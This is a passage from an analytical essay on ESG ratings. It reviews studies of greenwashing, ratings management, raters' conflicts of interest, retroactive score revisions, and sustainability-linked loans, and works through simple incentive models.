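If scores follow disclosure, one way to look for greenwashing is to compare the credit a company gets for its disclosures with its emissions. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) does this for 200 European companies in 2023, the 50 most valuable with usable data in each of four sectors: energy, materials, industrials and utilities.

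Their measure of "talk" is the company's grade from CDP, a non-profit that scores companies' answers to a climate questionnaire. They converted the grades to numbers from 0 for F to 8 for A. Their measure of "walk" is the company's emissions per unit of revenue, counting its own emissions and those from the energy it buys. They expressed both as standard deviations from the sector average and reversed the sign for emissions, so that a higher number means a cleaner company:

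gap = talk − walk

Suppose a sector has an average grade of 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and average emissions of 200 tonnes per million euros of revenue with a standard deviation of 100. A company that has an A, which counts as 8, and emits 300 tonnes per million euros has a talk score of (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5 and a walk score of −(300 − 200) / 100 = −1. The gap between the two scores is 2.5, so the company looks like a greenwasher. A negative gap means a company is cleaner than its grade suggests.

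The gaps had a standard deviation of 1.27. It would be about 1.41 if grades and emissions were unrelated, so the lower figure implies a weak correlation, roughly 0.2, between good grades and low emissions.

Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki then replaced CDP's grade with the environmental score from LSEG, which owns Refinitiv, and kept everything else the same. In the example above, an average score from LSEG would shrink the company's gap from 2.5 to 1. Across the 200 companies, the two versions of the gap correlated at 0.54. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about half of the 50 companies with the widest gaps using CDP's grade would not be among the widest 50 using LSEG's score.

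Even the correlation of 0.54 overstates how much CDP and LSEG agree. Both gaps subtract the same emissions figure, so they would correlate at 0.5 even if the two scores and the emissions were all unrelated.

The choice of score also changed which kinds of company looked suspicious. By CDP's grades, members of leading stock indexes such as the FTSE 100 had gaps 0.78 wider than other companies did, the strongest result in the study. The difference was only 0.02, close to zero, when measured with LSEG's scores. Someone using only CDP's grades would have concluded that companies in these indexes greenwash more.

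One result held up with both scores: companies using more renewable energy had narrower gaps. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki interpret this as a sign that expensive commitments are more credible than cheap ones. That may be true, but the result is partly built into the measure, because switching to renewable energy lowers a company's emissions, which narrows the gap whatever the company says about itself.

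A wide gap also doesn't prove that a company misled anyone. Airlines and recruitment agencies both count as industrials, and an airline will have far higher emissions per euro of revenue however well it is run. If it reports those emissions fully and honestly, it can get a good grade from CDP and still have a wide gap. The measure cannot distinguish this airline from a company that uses polished reporting to hide poor performance.

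### Boohoo before its scandal

Until July 2020, most ESG funds based in the United Kingdom held shares in Boohoo, a large British clothing retailer. Then, according to Raghunandan and Rajgopal, it emerged that factories using modern slavery had made much of its clothing. They describe this as the most notable of several recent scandals at companies with a reputation for high ESG standards.

The case shows that funds that claimed to select for good conduct could collectively miss severe labour abuse at a well-known company. One would expect this if the funds relied on scores based on published policies. But the funds' holdings don't prove that this happened, since a fund can buy a company for other reasons or misread a rating that contained a warning.

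A single case also can't show how often ratings fail. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have a top rating, and 2% of them have a scandal in a given year, compared with 4% of the other 800. That would mean four scandals a year at top-rated companies and 32 at the others. Journalists could write four embarrassing stories a year about top-rated companies, even though those companies had scandals at half the rate of the others. Judging the ratings requires comparing the two rates, and the violation records of thousands of companies are much more useful for that than the Boohoo case.

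### The defence that scores measure financial risk

Raters can fairly answer some of this evidence by pointing out that many ESG ratings, including MSCI's, focus on financial risk. That gives raters little reason to change those ratings over most labour violations. According to Raghunandan and Rajgopal, the median penalty for a labour violation was below $20,000, which is trivial for a large company. The federal workplace safety agency can't increase a penalty on the grounds that the violation killed a worker. A rating could ignore a violation with such a small penalty and still measure financial risk accurately.

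If that is the defence, though, the ratings should predict financial risk, and they seem to do so a little. Larcker and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dunn, Fitzgibbons and Pomorski in which shares of the companies with the lowest MSCI ratings were up to 15% more volatile than those of the companies with the highest. The ratings might also help to predict future risk, but the effect was modest. Larcker and colleagues also cite a study that found no evidence that ESG ratings predicted how shares would perform when Covid-19 struck.

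The defence also doesn't help the funds, because most of the money was in funds that told investors they considered more than financial risk. Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample, which held 97% of the money. In 22 of them, they found language that treated ESG issues as a reason to buy or avoid a company without mentioning financial consequences. They accept that some funds may have cared only about financial risk, which could explain part of their results.

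### Whether scores say anything about performance

It is well established that ESG raters reward disclosure, but their scores may still contain some information about performance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested two raters and found that a company's scores did not detectably respond to changes in its penalties or emissions over time. Their test could have missed a weak response or a lasting difference in scores between good and bad companies.

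Some of their other results suggest that conduct does affect ratings when raters can see it. ESG funds held fewer companies that had violated consumer protection laws. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest this is because such cases often involve the Department of Justice, attract press coverage and appear in company filings. A fine for unsafe scaffolding usually does none of these things.

Scores can also reflect performance if they measure it directly. Morningstar gives a Low Carbon label to funds whose companies have low Sustainalytics carbon risk scores, which take emissions into account. ESG funds with that label held companies whose direct emissions per dollar of revenue were lower by about a fifth of the average for all funds. Other ESG funds showed no comparable difference. The statistical evidence for the labelled funds is fairly weak, and their result is unsurprising because emissions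 help determine which funds get the label.

Another argument for rewarding disclosure itself is that people can check it later. Once a company publishes an emissions figure, an auditor can test it, a journalist can compare it with satellite data, and a regulator can fine the company if it is false. None of them can do much if the company publishes nothing. On this view, a rater that penalises missing answers helps create the evidence that better ratings would need.

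Voluntary disclosure is evidence of good conduct only when the claims are specific enough to be wrong. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki cite a 2008 study by Clarkson and colleagues, which found that companies that voluntarily disclosed hard, verifiable information tended to perform better. For looser narrative disclosures, the relationship was unclear or reversed. So a rater has good reason to credit a verified emissions figure, but much less reason to credit a page about the company's commitment to the planet. A business ethics policy falls in between, because anyone can confirm that it exists but not whether employees follow it.

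## How companies and raters change the score without changing conduct

A company that knows raters give points for policies can publish the policies it lacks. Ratings management means changing what a rater sees to raise a score without a matching change in conduct. It is hard to prove, because a company that writes a new environmental policy may also be cleaning up its plants. To test for it well, researchers need a case where a company suddenly gains a reason to score well on one issue. They can then check whether its score improves faster than its conduct could.

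### Scores that rise in the same month as their weights

*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found thousands of such moments in data from Sustainalytics. At the time, Sustainalytics gave a company a raw score from 0 to 100 on each of about 60 criteria, multiplied each score by a weight, and added the results. It sometimes changed the weights. If it raised the weight on a money-laundering policy from 1% to 2%, a company that went from 0 to 100 on that criterion would gain two points on its overall rating instead of one.

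The data cover 300 companies that Sustainalytics rated every month from August 2009 to September 2019, and contain nearly 1.8 million monthly scores on individual criteria. Cornaggia and Cornaggia estimated how a company's raw score on a criterion moved with its weight. They controlled for the company's usual score on that criterion, months in which the company improved across all criteria, and months in which companies in general improved on that criterion. The estimate therefore measures how a company's score changed when a criterion's weight rose more for that company than for others.

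When Sustainalytics raised a weight by one percentage point, the raw score rose by about 0.9 points in the same month, or about 14% of the average change in a raw score (6.56 points). Scores didn't fall when it lowered a weight.

Most companies probably didn't respond at all, and the average rise of 0.9 points out of 100 may come from large changes at a few. The most common raw scores were 0 and 100, so the average would rise by 0.9 if roughly one company in a hundred went from 0 to 100 by producing a policy it hadn't had before and the rest did nothing.

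Cornaggia and Cornaggia checked whether conduct improved too, using two sources that companies don't write themselves. RepRisk tracks news coverage and counts incidents that damage a company's reputation, such as spills and labour abuses. The US Environmental Protection Agency records how many pounds of toxic chemicals companies release, recycle, treat or transfer. The part of the scores that moved with the weights did not predict fewer incidents over the next year or less toxic waste over the next two years, apart from a tiny reduction in what companies sent off site.

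These null results are fairly weak evidence, because if one company in a hundred responds to a change in weight, even a sincere response would barely change the number of scandals. The timing and the type of criterion affected are more persuasive. Few companies can make their factories cleaner within a month, and the effect was strongest for what Sustainalytics calls preparedness, which covers many items that a company can satisfy by drafting a document, such as a human rights policy. Staff turnover and carbon intensity are much harder to change at short notice.

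Sustainalytics might instead have changed how it marked a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. New marking rules would explain why scores became more volatile in those months, but they alone don't explain why scores went up. The criteria Sustainalytics dropped averaged 61.5 in their last month, while the new ones started at 47.6, so it doesn't appear to have picked criteria on which companies already did well.

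Cornaggia and Cornaggia think companies most likely influence their scores at the last step of the rating process, when Sustainalytics sends them a draft and asks for comments. Sustainalytics's head of ESG research has written that his staff hear from "people inside firms who forcefully argue for their point of view". The researchers had no record of those conversations, so this part of their account is an inference.

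Companies with more to gain responded more. The response was generally larger where funds with words like "sustainable" or "climate" in their names held more of the shares, although Cornaggia and Cornaggia acknowledge that the pattern is not stark. It was also larger among companies that earned more of their revenue in Europe, where customers and investors have cared about ESG for longer, though European regulation could also explain this difference. The response was clearest on environmental criteria, and there was no statistically significant response on governance.

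### When silence stopped earning points

Refinitiv gave companies a much bigger push to publish data in April 2020, when it stopped awarding half marks for any data they didn't publish and began awarding none. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) followed 6,149 companies through the change. About 86% of them lost points, and the average company lost 7.8 out of 100.

Among companies that lost more than ten points, the share that had published a sustainability report rose from 40% to over 80% in two years, and the share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. Companies with larger losses also became more likely to answer S&P Global's questionnaire, and their S&P Global scores rose. The same paperwork therefore seems to have raised scores with both raters.

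Refinitiv wanted companies to publish more, and they did. But the companies that lost the most had begun to catch up before April 2020, so Kiesel and Schnitzler don't claim that the new rule caused the surge in reports.

Their results for carbon differ from those for reporting. Companies with high emissions tended to gain from the new rule because they already reported a lot, and some of them went on to cut their emissions relative to their size. The companies that lost points were mostly just starting to report. Kiesel and Schnitzler suggest that these companies' emissions might fall later, but the data end in 2023.

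Kiesel and Schnitzler cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether ratings improve companies' conduct. Clementino and Perkins concluded in 2021, from interviews at 18 Italian companies, that the companies were mainly improving their disclosure and not their performance. Chatterji and Toffel found in 2010 that companies with poor first ratings later improved their ESG performance more than companies with good first ratings. A bad rating can evidently lead a company to improve its performance, at least when the rating comes as a surprise and the company has obvious things to fix.

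### Raters with something to gain

Raters can also raise a score while the company's conduct stays the same. Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but a rater can still have a reason to please a company if the rater belongs to a group that sells that company something else.

*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) studies the 2019 takeovers of two ESG raters by Moody's and S&P Global. Thousands of companies were already paying Moody's or S&P Global for credit ratings, so the takeovers immediately made them customers of an ESG rater's parent company. Using more than 25,000 ratings, the paper compares how ESG ratings changed for these customers and for other companies.

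Customers' ratings rose by about 0.17 standard deviations relative to those of non-customers. If ratings follow a normal distribution, that would lift a company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th and raise an average customer's chance of landing in the top quarter from 25% to about 31%. The increase was larger for companies that did more business with the parent, and smaller for companies with more transparent ESG disclosures, where inflation would be easier to spot.

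Li and colleagues found that the ESG ratings became worse at predicting later ESG news. The ratings should have become better at this if clients scored higher because credit analysts, who see confidential information about their clients, had passed on good news to their new colleagues. Li and colleagues also found that clients with inflated ratings issued more green bonds, and that the higher ratings helped Moody's and S&P keep their credit-rating business.

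Moody's has since replaced its own ESG ratings with MSCI's, which removes its version of this conflict. MSCI has a different conflict, because its index fees grow with the funds that track its indexes. Suhas Sridharan told Emory Business that the fee may triple if a fund grows from $1 billion to $3 billion. Investors put money into funds that have done well, so a company that sells ESG indexes has a reason to want the best-performing shares to have ESG ratings high enough for inclusion.

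*ESG ratings of ESG index providers* (Agrawal, Liu, Sridharan and colleagues) compared MSCI's ratings with those of Refinitiv, which mainly sells data and had little index business. Among 1,449 American companies between 2012 and 2019, those with better stock returns got higher ratings from MSCI relative to Refinitiv. This pattern was concentrated among companies eligible for ESG indexes.

MSCI's focus on financial risk doesn't easily explain why eligibility for an index should matter, though it might be a reason to expect MSCI's ratings to have more to do with share prices than Refinitiv's. Sridharan also describes a test of whether MSCI simply knew more. Changes in MSCI's ratings didn't predict later regulatory penalties, board diversity or exposure to climate risk, and Refinitiv's ratings didn't move towards MSCI's over time.

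*Does an Agency's Index Business Influence Its ESG Ratings?* is weakened by having only one rater of each kind. MSCI and Refinitiv differ in many ways besides their index business, and any of those differences could explain the result. A co-author told Institutional Investor that the team was adding more raters. MSCI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

A rater's owners, as well as its customers, may influence its ratings. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied "sister firms", companies that share a major shareholder with the rater. After a change in the rater's ownership made a company a sister firm, that rater upgraded it, while other raters did not change its rating. Sister firms with high initial ratings later had poorer ESG performance. The upgrade was partly due to the shared owner passing on good news about the company, but the news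 concerned minor issues.

None of these studies found an analyst raising a score on request, and the effects are modest compared with the ordinary disagreement between raters. They are a problem for a reward scheme because they predictably favor companies with the right connections or a rising share price, whereas random errors help and hurt companies alike.

### Past scores that changed afterwards

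Anyone deciding whether to trust a rater would want to look at its past scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) found that Refinitiv's past ESG scores differed depending on when they were downloaded. They compared scores for 2011 to 2017 downloaded in September 2018 with scores for the same companies and years downloaded in September 2020.

Refinitiv had applied its new rule on missing data to past scores as well. The median overall score was 18% lower in the second download, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth in one version were also in the top tenth in the other.

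The rewriting also made the scores seem to predict stock returns. In the original data, companies with better environmental and social scores did not have higher returns afterwards. In the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned those extra returns by following the scores, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time.

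Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive, since investors choose between raters partly by how well their scores predict returns. The evidence for this motive is indirect. The new rule favoured companies that published a lot, and if those companies also had strong share prices, the link between scores and returns could have appeared unintentionally. A Refinitiv spokesperson rejected the study's claims, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*.

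Refinitiv had announced the 2020 change, but smaller, unannounced revisions continued. Between two downloads six weeks apart, in February and March 2021, 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 changed, although Refinitiv had altered the underlying data for only 6% of them. Some of these changes are probably harmless, because Refinitiv ranks companies against their peers and a correction to one company's data can shift the scores of many others. But Refinitiv had told customers in March 2020 that it would not change scores more than three years old.

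In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling an extra subscription to a record of its scores as they stood at earlier dates. A researcher who tests a rating against later events needs a record like that, or a copy saved at the time, because the rater may since have revised the scores in light of those events.

### A company's choice between two kinds of effort

The evidence so far doesn't show how large a reward should be. A bigger reward gives a company more reason to improve its conduct, but also more reason to improve its paperwork. A standard economic treatment of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which tries to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. Part of its answer is that workers who can earn a bonus on one task will neglect the others.

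The model below illustrates how that idea applies to ratings. It uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and does not estimate how any company behaves.

A company chooses an amount of real effort, e, which improves conduct, and an amount of presentation effort, g, which only improves the score. Its score is e + 2.5g, so an hour spent on presentation adds two and a half times as many points as an hour spent on conduct. For each point, it receives a reward of b. It also gains 1 from each unit of real effort even without a reward, because safer factories have fewer expensive accidents. Its total gain and cost are:

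gain = e + b(e + 2.5g)

cost = (e² + g²)/2 + 0.5eg

The squared terms make each kind of effort more expensive as the company does more of it. With the last term, doing more of one kind also raises the cost of the other. For example, it costs more to get managers to fix the factory when they are busy with the rater's questionnaire.

The company adds effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

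real effort: 1 + b = e + 0.5g

presentation effort: 2.5b = g + 0.5e

Solving the two equations together gives:

e = (4 − b)/3 and g = (8b − 2)/3

When b is below 0.25, the second formula gives a negative value for g. A company can't do a negative amount of presentation, so g is 0 and the first equation becomes e = 1 + b.

| Reward per point (b) | Real effort (e) | Presentation effort (g) | Score | Total reward |
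|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 2.83 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 4.67 | 12.33 | 24.67 |

A small reward works well. When b is at most 0.25, presentation isn't worth the trouble, so the company responds only by improving its conduct. Above 0.25, real effort declines as the reward grows. At b = 1, the company behaves as it would with no reward, but its score is six times as high and someone has paid 6 for the improvement. At b = 2, its conduct is a third worse than with no reward.

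Anyone who judged the scheme by the scores would think it a triumph.

How much of this depends on the numbers? Write k for the points that presentation earns (2.5 here) and c for how strongly the two kinds of effort compete (0.5 here). Once the company does some presentation, real effort is:

e = [1 + b(1 − ck)] / (1 − c²)

So real effort falls as the reward grows only if c × k is more than 1, and here it is 1.25. If presentation earned 1.5 points instead of 2.5, c × k would be 0.75, and real effort would keep rising, to 2 at b = 2. If the two kinds of effort didn't compete, real effort would be 1 + b regardless of presentation, so presentation would waste money without making conduct worse.

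The studies of Sustainalytics and Refinitiv give some reason to think that k is high, since the scores that moved most easily were those a company could raise with a document. They provide no evidence about c, which would be small if a large company with a separate reporting team can write policies without distracting its engineers, as may be the case. The most alarming result in the table, that rewards can make conduct worse, therefore depends on the assumption about c, which has the least evidence.

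Without the gain of 1 from unrewarded real effort, and with k and c as in the table, the company would do no real work at any level of reward, because presentation would always be the cheaper way to earn points. The model also leaves out the chance that somebody exposes a false claim. A fine for misleading the raters would make presentation less profitable, much as a lower k would.

### What averaging raters can and cannot remove

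How much noise an average removes depends on how far the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each of n raters makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. The average contains n separate errors and n(n − 1) overlaps between them, so the variance of its error is:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each rater's error has variance σ² = 1 and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ = 0.3, the average of four raters has an error variance of 0.3 + 0.7/4 = 0.475. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.25. With the same correlation, ten raters would reduce it only to 0.37, and no number of raters could reduce it below 0.3.

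Raters share errors when they share sources, such as a company's sustainability report or a purchased estimate of its emissions. In the extreme case, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 1 and a second rating adds no information, as when someone buys MSCI's ratings from both MSCI and Moody's.

Presentation effort raises scores instead of scattering them, so averaging across raters helps only if some of them aren't fooled. If four raters all give 2.5 points for a unit of presentation, the average is also 2.5, and the company makes the same choices as in the table. If one rater gives 2.5 points and the other three give none, presentation earns an average of 0.625 points per unit. At b = 1, the company would then put no effort into presentation, and its real effort would be 2 instead of 1.

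Including one rater that doesn't raise a company's score just for publishing documents improves an average more than including several that all count the same documents. Such raters may be scarce, though. The companies that published reports after losing points at Refinitiv saw their scores rise at S&P Global too.

### Effort aimed at one rater

Raters that reward different things create another opening, since a company can work on whatever its preferred rater happens to count. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* works this out for two investment funds and two raters. Each fund chooses common effort, x, which both raters reward, and single-rater effort, r, which raises one rater's score and lowers the other's:

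score from rater 1 = x√(1 − D/2) + r√(D/2)

score from rater 2 = x√(1 − D/2) − r√(D/2)

D measures how much the raters' methods differ. When D is near 0, the raters reward almost the same things, and when it is 1, their methods have nothing in common. As D grows, the first term in each formula shrinks and the second grows.

In the simplest version, funds earn a fixed margin on each investor and some investors stay out of the market. With the paper's illustrative parameters, x is then 0.24√(1 − D/2) and r is 0.105√(D/2), which gives:

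| Disagreement (D) | Common effort | Single-rater effort | Score from preferred rater | Score from other rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.023 | 0.233 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 0.178 | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.085 |

Single-rater effort triples and common effort falls by about a quarter. Each fund's score falls even with the rater it is trying to please. Common effort appeals to every investor who cares about ESG, while single-rater effort appeals only to those who share that rater's priorities, so the extra specialisation doesn't make up for the lost common effort. If most of the two funds' investors trust the same rater, both funds will target it.

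Single-rater effort changes more than presentation, because a fund that favours one rater holds different shares, and investors who agree with that rater are better off. If the raters' methods converged, common effort would increase, but those investors would have funds that suit them less well. In the model, convergence is sure to be worthwhile only if society values common effort enough. The model is theoretical, and nobody has fitted its parameters to data.

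The model also assumes that common effort doesn't worsen environmental or social outcomes, and convergence improves them only if common effort does. That is a generous assumption for ESG ratings. If two raters overlap mostly in giving credit for published policies, making them agree more would get investors more published policies without necessarily improving outcomes.

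## What happened when investors and lenders paid for good ratings

Lenders, investment funds and company boards have all offered rewards for good ESG scores. Loans are the easiest to study, because the contract sets out what the borrower must achieve and what it gets in return.

### What a sustainability-linked loan pays

A company can spend a sustainability-linked loan on anything, whereas a green loan has to pay for specific environmental projects. The sustainability-linked contract sets targets for one or more ESG indicators, and the interest rate falls if the borrower meets them or, in some contracts, rises if it misses them. Some indicators measure performance directly. *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2023) gives the example of the Italian electricity company Enel, which linked its interest rate to cutting direct emissions below 148 grams of carbon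 dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour by 2023.

Other contracts use a rating. Crown Holdings, an American packaging company, borrowed in 2019 at a rate that depended on its Sustainalytics rating. According to Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *ESG Lending*, a paper they revised in 2025, one notch changed the rate by 2.5 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and the discount could reach 5 at most. The average sustainability-linked loan in their data was $494.6 million. On that sum, one notch is worth:

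$494.6 million × 0.00025 = about $124,000 a year

For comparison, the interest rate on a 2020 loan to the computer maker HP would rise by 12.5 basis points if S&P lowered HP's credit rating by one notch. Lenders can evidently write larger incentives into a contract when they care about the outcome.

Borrowers also paid higher fees for sustainability-linked loans than for comparable ordinary loans, though the initial interest rates were about the same. Kim and colleagues compared the total cost separately for transparent loans, whose indicators or pricing terms they could find in public sources, and opaque loans, for which they found neither. The table converts their results into dollars for a loan of average size.

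| Item | Basis points | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| One notch of ESG rating (Crown's contract) | 2.5 | 124,000 |
| Largest possible discount (Crown's contract) | 5 | 247,000 |
| One notch of credit rating (HP's contract) | 12.5 | 618,000 |
| Extra cost of a transparent loan | 8 to 13 | 396,000 to 643,000 |
| Extra cost of an opaque loan | 16 to 18 | 791,000 to 890,000 |

On these figures, a company with Crown's terms could earn the full discount every year and still pay more than it would for an ordinary loan. Crown's is only one contract, and others may offer larger discounts. Still, companies that pay these fees probably want something from the loan besides the discount.

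The discount is smaller still if the company doesn't use the money. About half of these loans are credit lines, which a company can draw on when it needs cash. In the three years before taking an opaque loan, borrowers had drawn an average of 9% of their credit lines, compared with 23% at similar companies, and they didn't draw more afterwards. If Crown drew 9% of a $494.6 million line, a one-notch discount would save it about $11,000 a year. Some contracts also adjust the fee for keeping the line open, which would add a little to the savings.

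The targets are often weak too. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, graded loans to European Union and American borrowers from 0 to 6, with up to one point each for features such as relevant indicators, a clear benchmark and outside checks. The average grade was 3.47. Most loans had measurable indicators that matched the company's strategy, but only 15% had a clear benchmark that would show whether a target was ambitious, and only half had an independent check at least once a year. Forty percent had an explicit penalty for missing the target, while 17% offered a discount with no penalty. Loans with more indicators tended to have lower grades, so having more indicators doesn't mean a contract is more demanding.

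### Whether borrowers behaved better

Kim and colleagues consider three reasons a company might want such a loan, each implying a different pattern in its ESG performance. If the discount works as an incentive, performance should improve. If the company already has a good record and wants a bank to certify it, performance should start high and stay there. If the company wants only the label, performance should get worse, because the label takes the place of costlier work.

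They tested these predictions with Refinitiv's ESG scores for 451 borrowers and about 20,000 other companies between 2014 and 2022. Borrowers scored higher than other companies before they took the loans. Afterwards, those with transparent loans kept the same lead, while those with opaque loans lost 2.5 to 3 points out of 100 relative to other companies, or roughly 30% of the borrowers' initial lead. Kim and colleagues conclude that borrowers with transparent loans were certifying a real record and those with opaque loans were greenwashing.

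Refinitiv's scores are a doubtful way to judge this because they rise when a company publishes more. A company that is open about its loan may earn points for being open about everything else. Another test in the paper suggests this happened. When Kim and colleagues compared each borrower with a similar company in the same country and industry, transparent borrowers' ESG scores rose, but their direct emissions per dollar of revenue didn't fall. Opaque borrowers had lower scores and higher emissions per dollar of revenue, so their ESG performance probably did decline.

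Borrowers and lenders choose what to publish, and a company that expects to miss its targets has good reason to keep them quiet, so secrecy may not have caused the worse results. If a regulator forced every borrower to publish its terms, the public could spot weak contracts more easily, but the companies that signed them might pollute just as much.

Other studies disagree about whether the average borrower's scores improve after a loan. Auzepy and colleagues found no significant change in MSCI's overall, environmental or social scores. Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova found in 2023 that European borrowers' scores improved, mainly on the environment and governance. Kim and colleagues argue that the results conflict partly because the other studies mix transparent and opaque loans. The studies also use different raters and groups of companies, and a company's MSCI score can stay flat while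 its Refinitiv score rises. The number of studies that found better scores is therefore weak evidence of how many borrowers behaved better.

Some evidence besides the scores supports the case for certification. If investors learn something new about a company's commitment from a transparent loan, the company's share price should react, and Kim and colleagues found that share prices reacted more favourably to transparent loans than to opaque ones. Borrowers with transparent loans were also less likely to renegotiate when their ESG scores had improved, perhaps because they were content with the discounts they were about to receive. But Auzepy and colleagues found little share-price reaction to loans in the European Union, and American borrowers' shares fell by an average of 0.49% around the announcement.

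A certificate can help customers and investors find careful companies by showing which ones will accept public targets, even if earning it doesn't change those companies. But someone who pays for certificates hoping to make more companies careful may change very few of them.

### What the banks gained

Banks seem to give sustainability-linked loans to companies that are already likely to repay. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Du and colleagues studied 5,600 loans made between 2016 and 2024. Each percentage point of default risk made a company about 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a sustainability-linked loan instead of an ordinary one. Borrowers with sustainability-linked loans also defaulted less often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for borrowers' credit ratings before the loan. The contract itself therefore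 doesn't seem to have made borrowers safer.

Du and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the loans change behaviour, which is a stretch because the test concerns defaults. Enel could cut its emissions by a third without changing how likely it is to repay a bank. The earlier drafts provide more direct evidence about behaviour. According to Auzepy and colleagues, the 2023 draft used scores from three raters and found no significant change in borrowers' overall ESG performance.

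The finding on what banks gain has changed more. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2024 draft reported that banks attracted more deposits after making sustainability-linked loans. The 2026 version found this only for early lenders. Later entrants lost deposits relative to other banks, as did lenders on average over the whole period. Du and colleagues suggest that depositors first saw the loans as a sign of commitment and later suspected greenwashing. They don't observe what depositors thought, and probably few depositors knew which loans their bank had made. Still, sustainability-linked loans grew from 0.11% of the corporate loan market in 2016 to 9.75% in 2021, then shrank to 3.76% in 2024, which is consistent with the label losing some of its appeal.

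### Cheaper loans without a special contract

A lender can also reward a high score informally by charging the company less for an ordinary loan. In *Do Banks Price ESG Performance?*, Sohel, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) matched syndicated loans (large loans that several banks make together) from 2010 to 2023 with Refinitiv's ESG scores. A score one standard deviation higher went with an interest rate 10.64 basis points lower, which saves about $410,000 a year on a typical loan. This is more than four times what Crown gained from one notch.

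The difference was 8.69 basis points in the United States and 74.03 in Europe. The European figure needs some caution because the combined estimate is so close to the American one that European loans probably had little influence on it. A gap between the regions is still plausible, because European regulators push banks harder to consider ESG risks.

Earlier research is mixed. Sohel and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Goss and Roberts in which American companies whose social responsibility raised concerns paid 7 to 18 basis points more in interest than others. But they also cite a 2023 study of listed American companies in which those with higher environmental scores paid higher interest rates.

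Even where companies with good ESG scores get a discount on their loans, the score may not be the cause. Banks investigate large borrowers closely, and a company with careful managers may have both a good ESG score and a low risk of default. Raising the score with a few new policies would then not lower its interest rate. That would reassure anyone worried about greenwashing, but it would also mean that banks are pricing risk as usual rather than paying for ESG ratings.

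### Funds that buy after an upgrade

Funds reward companies less directly than lenders do. When a fund buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to whoever sold them, so the company gains only if its share price rises.

*Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* cites a 2019 study by Hartzmark and Sussman in which investors moved a lot of money in response to Morningstar's sustainability ratings of funds. It also cites a 2024 study in which fund managers changed their holdings to improve those ratings, which hurt the funds' financial performance.

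When a fund buys an upgraded company, it may be following the rating or it may have noticed that the company improved. To tell these apart, one needs an upgrade that the company did nothing to earn. Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi (2023), in *Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?*, found a large set of them at Refinitiv, which scores each company by its rank among others in its industry:

score = (number of worse companies + 0.5 × number of equal companies) / number of companies with data

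Refinitiv's score is the number of companies that do worse, plus half the number that do equally well (including the company itself), divided by the total. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and one of them does better than four and worse than five. Its score is (4 + 0.5)/10 = 0.45, which Refinitiv calls "satisfactory". If Refinitiv then starts covering ten smaller companies, eight of which do worse, the score rises to (12 + 0.5)/20 = 0.625, which counts as "good", although the company has changed nothing.

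In 2015, Refinitiv expanded its ESG coverage from the 1,000 or so largest American companies to about 3,000. Small companies tend to have worse ESG scores, and the ratings of companies already covered rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points. Those companies' ratings from Sustainalytics and KLD showed no comparable jump.

The published version of *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* (2026) found that ESG funds became more likely to add a company to their portfolios when the expansion raised its rating. The upgrade didn't lead them to buy more shares in companies they already owned.

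The 2023 draft attributed the effect mostly to funds that track an index, which have to follow the index's rules. The published version also finds the effect among active ESG funds, whose managers choose shares themselves and could have checked why the ratings had risen. The effect was stronger at active funds that were smaller, charged lower fees or held more companies, all of which leave less money for checking each company.

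Choi and colleagues also looked for changes in companies' conduct, including toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions, legal violations and board independence, and found none. The ESG funds didn't propose more shareholder votes on environmental or social matters either. These results are weak evidence about incentives, since a company that has just received an upgrade it did nothing to earn has no new reason to improve. The study shows more clearly that funds will pay for a higher score even when it doesn't reflect better conduct.

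Other studies of unearned rating changes found a response mainly among individual investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (2025) reports that individuals responded strongly to such upgrades, especially at well-known companies, while institutions appeared indifferent. Rzeźnik, Hanley and Pelizzon (2022), in *Investor Reliance on ESG Ratings and Stock Price Performance*, studied a change in Sustainalytics' method. Individual investors who relied on the new ratings moved share prices temporarily, but mutual funds showed no similar response. These results may be consistent with those of Choi and colleagues, who looked at ESG funds in particular. Such funds are a small part of the market, so an average across all funds or institutions could easily hide their purchases.

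### What companies did after their rating changed

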